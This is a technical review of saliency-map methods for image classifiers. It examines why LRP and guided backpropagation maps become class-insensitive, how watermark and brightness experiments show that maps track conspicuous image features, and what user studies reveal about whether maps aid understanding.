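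The columns of the product move closer together with each multiplication because every new column is a weighted average of the old ones and so lies between them. Suppose there are two pixels, every layer has the matrix [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]], and the output relevance is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
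| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After one layer, the "cat" map gives more relevance to the first pixel, and the "dog" map gives more to the second. Each layer multiplies the difference between the maps by 0.3, so after four layers both give more relevance to the first pixel, by nearly the same amount. Both maps still add up to 1, so LRP's conservation of relevance doesn't prevent them from becoming nearly identical.

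The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles only if their units share no inputs, in which case averaging never mixes them. This happens in convolutions with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Overlapping filters do combine them, but more slowly than fully connected layers do.

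A theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't establish what happens in a network with 16, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues ran a simulation with random non-negative matrices modelled on the layers of VGG-16. The product of the matrices converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications. That direction still depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, since both affect the matrices.

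### Measuring where the information disappears

To follow the loss through a real network, Sixt and colleagues devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagate both downwards by the method's rules, and compute the cosine similarity between the results at each lower layer. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so the choice of starting vector affects only the scale of the result.

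They applied it to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. Of the modified backpropagation methods, all but DeepLIFT converged to a similarity of at least 0.99, though LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for positive-only LRP was within a millionth of 1, so the problem is not confined to very deep networks. For convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position. A similarity of 1 at every position means that the upper layers cannot change the detail at any position, but they can still make one region brighter than another.

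Their simplest test, the random-class check (also called Random Logit), compares an image's maps for the correct class and for a random one, as in the experiment on video classifiers. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The weight randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one photograph, Sixt and colleagues computed positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled each from 0 to 1. The absolute differences over all the pixels added up to only 0.000371.

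Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an LRP map, as the theorem predicts when the new class score is negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its sign-reversed version, and reported the higher similarity. Without this step, a map whose two colours had merely swapped might have looked sensitive to the network.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

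DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the image with its response to a reference, such as a black or blurred image, and passes the differences back through the layers. It separates positive from negative relevance, as the other methods do, but at every layer a negative weight turns negative relevance above into positive relevance below, and vice versa. Its matrices therefore contain negative entries, so the averaging argument no longer applies.

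Suppose the relevance is (0.6, 0.4) for one class and (0.4, 0.6) for another. The non-negative matrix from the table turns these into (0.58, 0.42) and (0.52, 0.48), which are closer together. The matrix [[1.2, −0.5], [−0.2, 1.5]] also has columns that add up to 1, but it produces (0.52, 0.48) and (0.18, 0.82), which are further apart. Its negative entries subtract relevance, which can preserve or enlarge a difference that averaging would reduce.

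Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between positive and negative relevance from DeepLIFT. The altered method converged, as they had predicted. Because nothing else changed, this result is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of unrelated methods would be.

Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, however. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also passes back negative contributions, but it still converged on both large networks. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 preserved more information on VGG-16 and made the maps noisier.

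### The alignment account

The rank-1 theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't a fixed product of matrices because the signals it discards depend on the signals themselves. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, which discards weak as well as negative signals.

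They define alignment as the cosine similarity between the map and the image, and show that all four methods use what they call a negative filtering rule. At each layer, such a rule removes terms from the gradient so that the rest matches the layer's activations more closely. Imagine the weights of eight hidden units as arrows in different directions, and the image as another arrow. The ReLU switches off the units whose arrows point away from the image. A negative backward signal would reverse some of the other arrows, and the filtering rule removes those. The remaining arrows all point to the same side as the image, so their sum points roughly towards it.

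Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a random network with one hidden layer and many units, the map approximately equals the image if the weights have mean zero and are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Nie and colleagues' normally distributed weights are a special case, so this theorem does make milder assumptions, as Zheng and colleagues claim. Their second theorem covers deeper networks. If the relevance arriving at a hidden layer already matches the layer's activations, the map below that layer will be at least as well aligned with the image as it would be with random relevance.

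The second theorem has stricter conditions. It requires the units' weight vectors to have the same length and be at right angles to each other. Large random layers approximately meet these conditions. When Zheng and colleagues measured a trained VGG-16, its weight vectors were more similar to each other and varied more in length, and its maps were less well aligned with the image. The theory therefore describes random networks better than the trained networks people want to explain.

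Zheng and colleagues ran several experiments to decide between their account and the earlier ones. In one, they filled VGG-16 with weights that were isotropic but not normally distributed, and the maps matched the image about as well as with normal weights. The match was much worse with independent uniform weights between −1 and 1. They conclude that the earlier theory made the wrong prediction. But Nie and colleagues proved only that normal weights are sufficient for image recovery, so their result doesn't predict what happens with other weights.

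In another experiment, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. In one fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-1 account, which they read as predicting that no change in the upper layers can affect the maps. However, removing nearly all the weights tends to produce columns of zeros and units that share no inputs, and the rank-1 theorem explicitly excludes both.

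The last comparison by Zheng and colleagues tests the suggestion by Binder, Weber and colleagues that large activations keep maps similar after randomisation. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest non-zero tenth of a layer's activations. The two maps differed when the pass started in the lower layers, but were practically the same when it started in the upper layers. This counts against large activations as the main cause in these methods. For positive-only LRP, the result is also expected from the rank-1 theorem, because the starting point hardly matters if enough layers follow.

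### Where the explanations agree

| | Image recovery | Rank-1 convergence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet with max-pooling | Positive-only LRP and methods with the same rule | Guided backpropagation, RectGrad, positive-only LRP, deep Taylor decomposition |
| Weights in the proof | Random and normal | Random or trained | Random and isotropic |
| Main condition | Many small filters | Many layers whose units share inputs | Many units, and for deeper networks equal lengths and right angles |
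| What the map shows | The image, filtered by the trained layers | A pattern set by the image and the lower layers | The image, filtered by the trained layers |

In all of these accounts, the loss comes from discarding negative values, which would otherwise cancel some of the positive ones. The rank-1 theorem explains why the upper layers stop mattering, even in a trained network, but not why the remaining pattern looks like the photograph. The other two accounts explain the resemblance but, strictly speaking, only for random weights. For positive-only LRP, the two kinds of explanation complement each other well.

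Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps more favourably than earlier critics did. They think the maps show the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. It is reasonable to say that the maps show the information that gets through the lower layers, but calling this the evidence for a particular decision goes too far, because the map looks the same for every class.

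They also found a use for the maps by feeding them back into the network as images. A ResNet18 trained on small photographs from ten classes was more often correct about a photograph when it responded to the guided backpropagation map much as it had to the photograph itself. This comparison gives new information about the model, but a person looking at the map would not have that information, because it comes from running the network a second time.

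### Whether new LRP rules solve the problem

Composite LRP uses the basic rule, which keeps negative contributions, in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey report that combining rules by layer produces more faithful maps in practice than using any single rule. Sixt and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the network. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, randomising those layers made whole regions of the composite map brighter or darker but left the fine detail within each region unchanged, much as in Guided Grad-CAM. In ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer after its convolutions, composite LRP still converged across the whole image.

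Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the four-layer example, the maps for "cat" and "dog" differ by only 0.008 at each pixel, and rescaling after the subtraction would stretch that difference to the full display range. The result depends on the class, but it magnifies the small amount of class information that the backward pass preserved. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they expect the effect to disappear if the backward pass then goes through additional fully connected layers.

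The γ-rule keeps all contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note that it turns into the positive-only rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem. They also prove limits on the size of scores under the αβ-rule that don't depend on the size of the weights, and use these limits to explain LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. This is a weaker explanation than convergence, because a limit on the scores doesn't fix their pattern. The limit is also loose. For α = 2 and β = 1 in a network of 16 layers, it allows a range of about three billion times the starting value.

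Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the positive-only rule, doesn't justify the rule either. It derives the rule by approximating the network with its slope at a nearby root point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that this root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning the region around the input where the gradient is constant. Otherwise, the approximation error in a ReLU network has no limit.

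The basic LRP rule avoids convergence because, in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, it equals gradient times input, and it shares that method's drawbacks. It is also less stable than the other rules that Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) tested in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5 per cent, while the other rules' maps changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. They show that several LRP rules solve the same optimisation problem with different reference flows, but state that this doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

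Changing the rules therefore addresses the criticism only where negative relevance is preserved throughout the backward pass, and it usually makes the map noisier. To tell whether an LRP map can depend on the class, a user needs to know the rule used in each layer and the network's architecture.

### Checking two classes before relying on a map

The random-class check takes much less computation than the weight test because it needs only a second backward pass through the same network. It is most informative on an image of two objects that the network can recognise, such as a cat and a dog. If the maps for the two classes are nearly the same, neither can explain why the network scored one class higher. A radiologist could run the same check on a scan that shows signs of two diseases.

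Photographs with a single object are less suitable for comparing maps across labels. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared maps for competing labels on such photographs and found that many widely used saliency methods gave nearly the same map whichever label was being explained. Their method, CASE, isolates the features that distinguish the predicted class, and its maps were more specific. Some of the similarity in the other methods may be legitimate, though, because the one visible object can be the main evidence both for the right label and against a wrong one. In that case, a method with signed scores should highlight the same region for both labels, but with opposite signs.

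Two classes can also share real evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates saliency methods on satellite and aerial images, warns that an object in the scene may influence the scores of both the target class and the comparison class. Their maps can then be similar even when the method works correctly. Comparing the target with several classes, some related to it and some not, helps to distinguish this case from a method that ignores the class.

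The choice of measure also affects this check. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so a map and its exact negative count as identical. This catches maps that only change sign, but it also penalises a method that correctly shows the same region as evidence for one class and against another. The paper uses the result to check whether a map is specific to its class, not to measure faithfulness. Noisy maps would score well, as in the weight test.

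If a method fails, cosine similarity convergence shows the layer at which the relevance stops depending on the layers above. A developer can then try a rule that keeps negative values in those layers, or switch to a method based on the true gradient. A failure may not matter for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of predicting Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, where local low-level features may be enough and there is little conflicting evidence. A map that reflects only the lower layers could still mark the relevant tissue, but it would look much the same if the upper layers had learned to draw the wrong conclusion from that tissue.

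## Comparing a map with what the image alone shows

A model-free baseline is a picture made from the photograph without any network. One example is the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness. Others are the raw pixel values and a blob in the centre of the frame, where photographers tend to place their subject. If a saliency map looks much like a baseline, the viewer could have got most of it from the photograph alone.

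In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps computed for three photographs using Inception v3. Several maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least under randomisation. The researchers then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

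The subject of a photograph is usually in focus and the background often isn't, so an edge detector tends to highlight the subject. Its output can therefore contribute to the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warn of, even though the detector doesn't use a network.

A map can look like an edge detector's output and still depend on the network. The edge-like SEAMS maps, for example, changed when the network's weights did. A trained network may rely on outlines, and an accurate map would then show them. Unlike the randomisation tests, the baseline checks whether the map shows the viewer anything that the photograph doesn't.

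Baselines are most useful when they get the same score as the maps. For the leaves in *FedXCrop*, an edge detector's hit rate on the diseased spots would help show how much of SmoothGrad's success came from contrast alone.

### A watermark with three different roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps reflect what a network has learned or merely what stands out in the image. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and added a translucent, light-coloured logo with text to some of them. They prepared three versions of the data:

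- *linked*: 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats carry the watermark;
- *balanced*: 50 per cent of each carry it;
- *absent*: no photograph carries it.

For each version, they trained small convolutional networks from five random starts on each of five splits of the data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing gives 0.5. In the linked version, a network that used only the watermark would score 0.80.

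| Watermark in training | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on the linked version clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes, because its presence shifted predictions for many cats towards "dog" and its absence shifted predictions for many dogs towards "cat". AUROC fell less on photographs without any watermark, since its absence affected both classes alike.

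Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, the ε-rule and αβ-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and Gradient SHAP, a method related to integrated gradients that samples random points between the baseline and the image.

They also used the raw pixel values and a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, as model-free baselines. The filter adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. In a uniform area, the result is zero. At a straight border between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.6 on the dark side and −0.6 on the bright side.

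After removing the signs from all the maps, they calculated the watermark's relative importance:

average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

A value of 1 means these pixels get no more than their share. In photographs without the watermark, the same pixels scored about 1.0 to 1.2. The next table gives the averages for photographs with the watermark, cats and dogs combined.

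| Method | Linked in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All the methods except deconvolution gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance, whatever its role in training. The Laplace filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark about as much importance as four of the methods did for the balanced networks. The highest values came from networks trained on images without watermarks.

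Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained from 45 per cent (for deconvolution) to 67 per cent (for the ε-rule). Whether the watermark had been linked or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the photograph.

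The researchers considered two other explanations, but the results fit neither. The first is that a network can use an uninformative watermark by subtracting it from the animal underneath, so its map might be right to highlight the watermark. In that case, the maps for the balanced networks should have given the watermark more importance than the maps for networks trained without watermarks, but they gave it less. The second is that the watermark was highlighted because it was new, but it also scored well above 1 in networks that had processed it thousands of times during training.

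When the watermark always appears in the same place, an empty area there is as informative as the watermark itself. Maps that reflected this should also have highlighted the area in photographs without a watermark, but the linked networks' maps gave it close to average importance.

### Brightness and the choice of zero

The watermark has sharp edges and is brighter than what it covers. To separate these two properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were the same, and newly trained networks classified them about as well as before. The Laplace filter also gave the same result once the signs were removed.

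For Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, however, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients also showed lower importance for the linked and balanced networks, but no visible change for the third group. Deconvolution still gave the watermark extra importance, and the αβ-rule did too in at least two of the three groups.

Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients and the ε-rule all multiply by the input, which explains most of this. In the inverted encoding, the bright watermark has values near zero, so its scores shrink. The baseline has also changed from a black image to a white one, and a light watermark differs little from white. But the viewer sees the same photograph and the same prediction, and cannot tell that the watermark's prominence in the map depends on how the software stores brightness.

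A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the linked version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The networks trained on the linked version again relied on the cue, here brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced data.

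Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of training. The gap was wider for the linked networks, especially under the αβ-rule, so training did have some effect. The pattern is again consistent with multiplication by the input, because a lighter picture has higher lightness values.

Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, was the exception. Its maps didn't vary with lightness in the balanced networks or in those trained without the manipulation. In the linked networks, its maps gave lightness slightly more importance for both darkened and lightened pictures, as an accurate map should when both are informative. In this experiment, at least, deconvolution's maps reflected what the networks had learned.

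### The watermark in the horse pictures

The watermark experiment re-examines a well-known success of saliency maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a model that distinguished horses from cars. LRP maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. The researchers credited LRP with exposing the model's reliance on the watermark. Many people have since cited the case as evidence that maps can reveal shortcuts, which are cues that work on the training data but have nothing to do with the object.

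Clark and colleagues took their αβ settings from that study and also found that the watermark stood out in the maps of networks that relied on it. But it stood out in the maps of networks with no reason to rely on it, too. Highlighting is evidence of reliance only if it is more likely when the network relies on the cue than when it doesn't. Under the αβ-rule, the average relative importance was 2.0 for the linked networks and 1.7 for the balanced ones, so a highlighted watermark should only slightly raise a viewer's confidence that the network uses it.

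The horse model may still have used the watermark. The map may have helped someone notice it and count how often it appeared in each class, though an edge detector might have drawn attention to the same text. The uneven counts, together with a test of whether removing the watermark changes the prediction, are much better evidence than the map that the model used it.

Clark and colleagues suspect that other successes have the same explanation. Brain lesions in magnetic resonance images and cancerous cells in tissue samples often stand out from their surroundings. A map may highlight them correctly only because it highlights whatever stands out. Benchmarks with artificial lesions have the same weakness if the lesions are conspicuous.

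### How far the conclusion reaches

The study seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but its design and its own numbers suggest several objections.

The figure of 2 to 3 per cent understates how much training affects the maps of watermarked photographs. Clark and colleagues calculated it over all test photographs, but half of these have no watermark, so training could make little difference to them. The large gap between photographs with and without a watermark also inflates the total variation. The averages and standard errors in the paper's supplement allow a rough calculation for the watermarked photographs alone. For these, the difference between linked and balanced training explains about 9 per cent of the variation for deconvolution, 11 per cent for integrated gradients and 19 per cent for the αβ-rule.

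All five methods gave the watermark more importance in the linked networks than in the balanced ones. On the same figures, someone given one integrated gradients map from each kind of network, both of watermarked photographs, could identify the network that relied on the watermark roughly 70 per cent of the time by picking the map that gave it more importance. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The maps therefore carry information about the network, but a user normally has a map from only one network and can't make this comparison.

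Removing the signs may have hidden more of the signal. In a network that has learned to disregard the watermark, some of the watermark's pixels may count for "dog" and others against, and the two may nearly cancel. In a network that links the watermark to "dog", the pixels' scores should add up to evidence for "dog". Without signs, opposing scores add together instead of cancelling in both networks. Clark and colleagues wanted a measure of general importance that didn't depend on the class, and many displays omit the signs. The result applies to those displays, but it doesn't show that signed scores contain so little information.

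The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. Four of the five multiply by the input, and the fifth, deconvolution, depends little on a network's upper layers. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 weight test most clearly, so the experiment does not show whether those two would also fail. They also used only one type of small network and left every method at its default settings.

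The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half the photographs in each class carried the watermark, and 0.85 when most of the dog photographs did. The unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their class scores, so maps that highlighted it may have been accurate. Clark and colleagues judge a map by whether the highlighted region carries information about the correct label, but a developer may also want to know about an irrelevant region that changes the network's class scores.

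The maps are harder to defend for the balanced networks. These networks' AUROC was almost the same whether the watermark was linked to dogs, balanced or absent, so it had little net effect on how they ranked cats and dogs. Yet their unsigned maps gave the watermark 1.7 times the average importance, the same as the Laplace filter did. This comparison supports the narrower conclusion that users of these methods cannot infer from a highlighted watermark in one unsigned map that the network relies on it.

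### Outlines that come from the segments

LIME and KernelSHAP don't use gradients, so explanations based on the backward pass don't apply to them. They divide the photograph into segments, or superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They hide random sets of segments, record how the class score changes and fit a simple model that gives each segment a single score.

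The image can dominate these maps as well. *Playing the Network Backward* compared maps from a trained VGG-16 with maps from a copy with entirely random weights, using 565 photographs. The rank correlations use absolute values, and the HOG score compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

| Method | Rank correlation | HOG score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 |
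| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |

For KernelSHAP, the order of the pixels after randomisation was almost unrelated to the original order, but the edges in the map stayed largely in place. The software computes the segments from the photograph before it runs the network, so both maps have the same segment borders and differ only in the segments' colours. A vision transformer gave similar HOG scores of about 0.86. On a randomised ResNet-50, the maps became uniform because hiding segments no longer affected the network's output.

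Segments tend to follow the outlines of objects, so even a meaningless map can show a neatly cut-out dog. The natural baseline for methods that score segments keeps the same segments and gives them random scores. Both maps then contain the same shapes, so the real map can add information only through which segments it ranks highly.

Segments can also inflate a score. The pointing game counts a hit when a map's highest point lies on the object. On the vision transformer, KernelSHAP had the best result in the paper, with hits in 96.1 per cent of the photographs. But all the pixels in its top segment share the highest value, and a hit required only one of them to lie on the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel at random from the top segment, KernelSHAP fell below one of their own methods, which had reached 85.5 per cent under the usual rule.

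The colour that replaces a hidden segment matters too. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph of a sticking plaster for which LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of eight replacement colours, including black, the segment's own average and the average of its neighbours. If the new colour is close to the old one, hiding the segment changes little. If the segment has a distinctive shape, the network may recognise the object from its silhouette. Filling the gap with realistic image content did put the plaster first, but this is a single example.

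### Heatmaps as evidence that a photograph is fake

Online marketplaces give refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators can now forge. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such forgeries and asked whether a saliency map could justify its decision to a customer who appeals. They compared 15 saliency methods with three controls that do not use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map.

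Their main test is an occlusion test that blurs the highest-ranked regions. A map passes if the detector's score falls further than it does for a random map, with the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above zero. They also took 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area and measured how well each map matched that area. They used a precision score that reaches 1 if every edited pixel ranks above every unedited one.

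| Map | Advantage over random when blurred | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.170 |
| Centre blob | 0.037, interval includes zero | 0.462 |
| Edge map | 0.015, interval includes zero | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| Their own combined map | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.006, interval includes zero | 0.112 |

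The centre blob is the same for every photograph, yet it matched the edited region about as well as the best saliency map did because of where the edits were. For the eight largest edits, which are big enough to cover much of the centre, the blob scored 0.925 and the combined map 0.743. For the 58 small edits, the combined map scored slightly higher, 0.336 against 0.290. Without the blob for comparison, the map's score of 0.466 would have looked like good evidence that it finds forgeries.

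In the blurring test, by contrast, 12 of the 15 methods beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did so on 60 fully generated ones, but the centre blob and the edge map never did. The highlighted regions therefore had some effect on the detector's score. However, the occlusion map's advantage is partly built in, because the method hides patches to make its map and the test also hides regions. Beating the random map is also an easier standard than the researchers' stated rule, which requires a map to beat the best control. On edited photographs, the centre blob averaged 0.037 and the weakest of the 12 methods averaged only 0.045, so that method may not be better than the blob.

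The result also depends on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and with that version none of the maps beat the random one. When a detector's output is nearly the same for every photograph, blurring hardly changes its score, whichever region a map selects. On the earlier version, replacing the regions with an average colour instead of blurring them also turned one group of methods' advantage into a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the final detector. They offer their map as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation.

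The researchers found the detector's most serious fault without a map. An early version scored an almost perfect 0.9999, but the real and generated photographs were in different file formats. When they saved the generated photographs in the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the format. A file format leaves traces across the whole image, so a map had no specific region to highlight.

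### Planting a cue

A developer who wants to use saliency maps to look for shortcuts can first test whether the maps would reveal a known shortcut. The following procedure adapts the design of Clark and colleagues to address some of the objections to it.

1. Choose a cue that resembles the shortcuts likely to occur in the real data, and make it no more conspicuous than the objects in the images.
2. Prepare two training sets from the same images. In one, add the cue mainly to a single class. In the other, add it equally often to every class.
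3. Train several networks on each set, with different random starts.
4. Add the cue to test images and record how much each network's class scores change. The change should be large for the first group and close to zero for the second.
5. Compute the maps of the same test images for every network, in the form that users will see. If the method gives meaningful signs, keep a signed copy as well.
6. For each image, compare the importance of the cue in the two groups, and report how often it is higher in a network that relies on the cue. Chance is 50 per cent.
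7. Measure the importance of the cue in a suitable model-free baseline, to see how much of it comes from the image alone.

Comparing maps of the same image across networks cancels out differences between images, which could otherwise hide a small effect. The second training set should contain the cue. In the watermark experiment, the maps gave the watermark more importance for networks that had never seen it than for networks that relied on it. If the only comparison had been with networks that had never seen the watermark, relying on it would have seemed to lower its importance in the maps.

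The result applies to similar cues in similarly designed networks. A method that reveals a logo in one corner may miss a change in lightness or a file format. The comparison also measures the maps without testing their viewers, who may overlook a difference that is clear in the measurements.

If the developer already suspects a cue, step 4 on the finished network is enough, because adding and removing the cue directly measures whether the network relies on it. A map could add the most when nobody has thought of the cue yet. Planting a cue that the maps' users don't know about comes closest to that situation.

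## Testing whether maps help people understand a model

A computer can measure differences between two maps that a person would not notice. Researchers run user studies to find out what people learn from maps, asking participants to answer questions with or without the maps. In an AI-focused task, the questions are about the model, such as what it will predict for a new image or whether it relies on a shortcut.

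### Designing the test

A test should compare two groups that differ only in whether they see the maps. One group sees images with the model's predictions, and the other sees the same images and predictions plus the maps. Without the first group, nobody can tell how much people would have worked out from the predictions alone. It is also safer to put different people in each group, because participants who judge the same images first without maps and then with them may do better the second time just from practice.

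Another group of participants can see a baseline made without the model instead of a real map. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included such a group because people might pay closer attention whenever they get something that looks like an explanation, whatever it contains.

A test of understanding needs a question whose answer researchers can check. In many studies, participants predict the model's output for a new image, which someone who understands the model should be able to do. But if the image shows a cat and a dog and its map highlights the cat, participants can infer the prediction from the map without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues therefore showed maps while participants were learning and hid them during the test.

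The test also needs images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 images. A person who always expects the right label will anticipate 95 of its outputs, so a map can help with at most five. Researchers therefore tend to include many more errors than the model would normally make. This gives the maps a fair chance, but the overall score then doesn't carry over to everyday use, and it is more informative to report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

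Participants should also know which question the map is meant to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that highlighted fur may help explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose a dog over a cat. A viewer with the wrong comparison in mind can misread an accurate map.

### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether a map is clear, or whether it makes them trust the model, is easier than testing what they have learned from it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) collected ratings of clarity and trust for gradient maps from three versions of a network. One had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. The third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature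 maps, which made the saliency maps less noisy.

The raters were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They gave each map two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether it provided enough information to understand the decision and one for whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows their average ratings alongside the networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

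| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on clothes | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students placed the most trust in the smoothed network, which misclassified about twice as many ordinary images as the network they trusted least. Its resistance to deliberate attacks might have justified their trust, since it classified 53.9 per cent of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary network. But the students could not see this resistance in the maps. Their comments show that they liked maps that had little noise and matched the object, the same standard of plausibility that misled earlier judges of saliency maps.

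Bhusal and colleagues asked students to rate the maps, which is a sensible way to learn how people perceive them. But the study had no task with a right answer, so it doesn't show whether the smoother maps helped anyone understand the network. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same students to predict which images each network would get wrong.

### Counting the results of 68 studies

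Ratings and performance often diverge, so Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed only studies that measured performance. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up references, and found 68 user studies in 52 publications. All used real saliency maps from real networks. Thirty-seven studies had AI-focused tasks, 27 had image-focused tasks, and four had both.

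Forty-seven of the studies compared maps with no maps. Of these, 55 per cent found some benefit, 70 per cent found some null effect (no detectable difference), and 30 per cent found some negative effect, such as lower accuracy or slower answers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a single study can count in more than one category. For example, a study would count in all three if maps improved people's answers when the model was wrong, made no difference when it was right, and slowed everybody down. The percentages correspond to 26 studies with a benefit and 33 with a null effect, so at least 12 studies must have found both.

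The counts record only whether a result occurred somewhere in a study, not its size or how many conditions it appeared in, so the 55 per cent figure is not the chance that a map will help. A study with many conditions has more chances to be counted in each category. A study may also have found no effect because it had too few participants to detect one, and Müller set no minimum for sample size or quality. Only 53 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. In about half of the publications, the user study was added to a paper on a new technical method, and the method's inventors presumably hoped for a good result.

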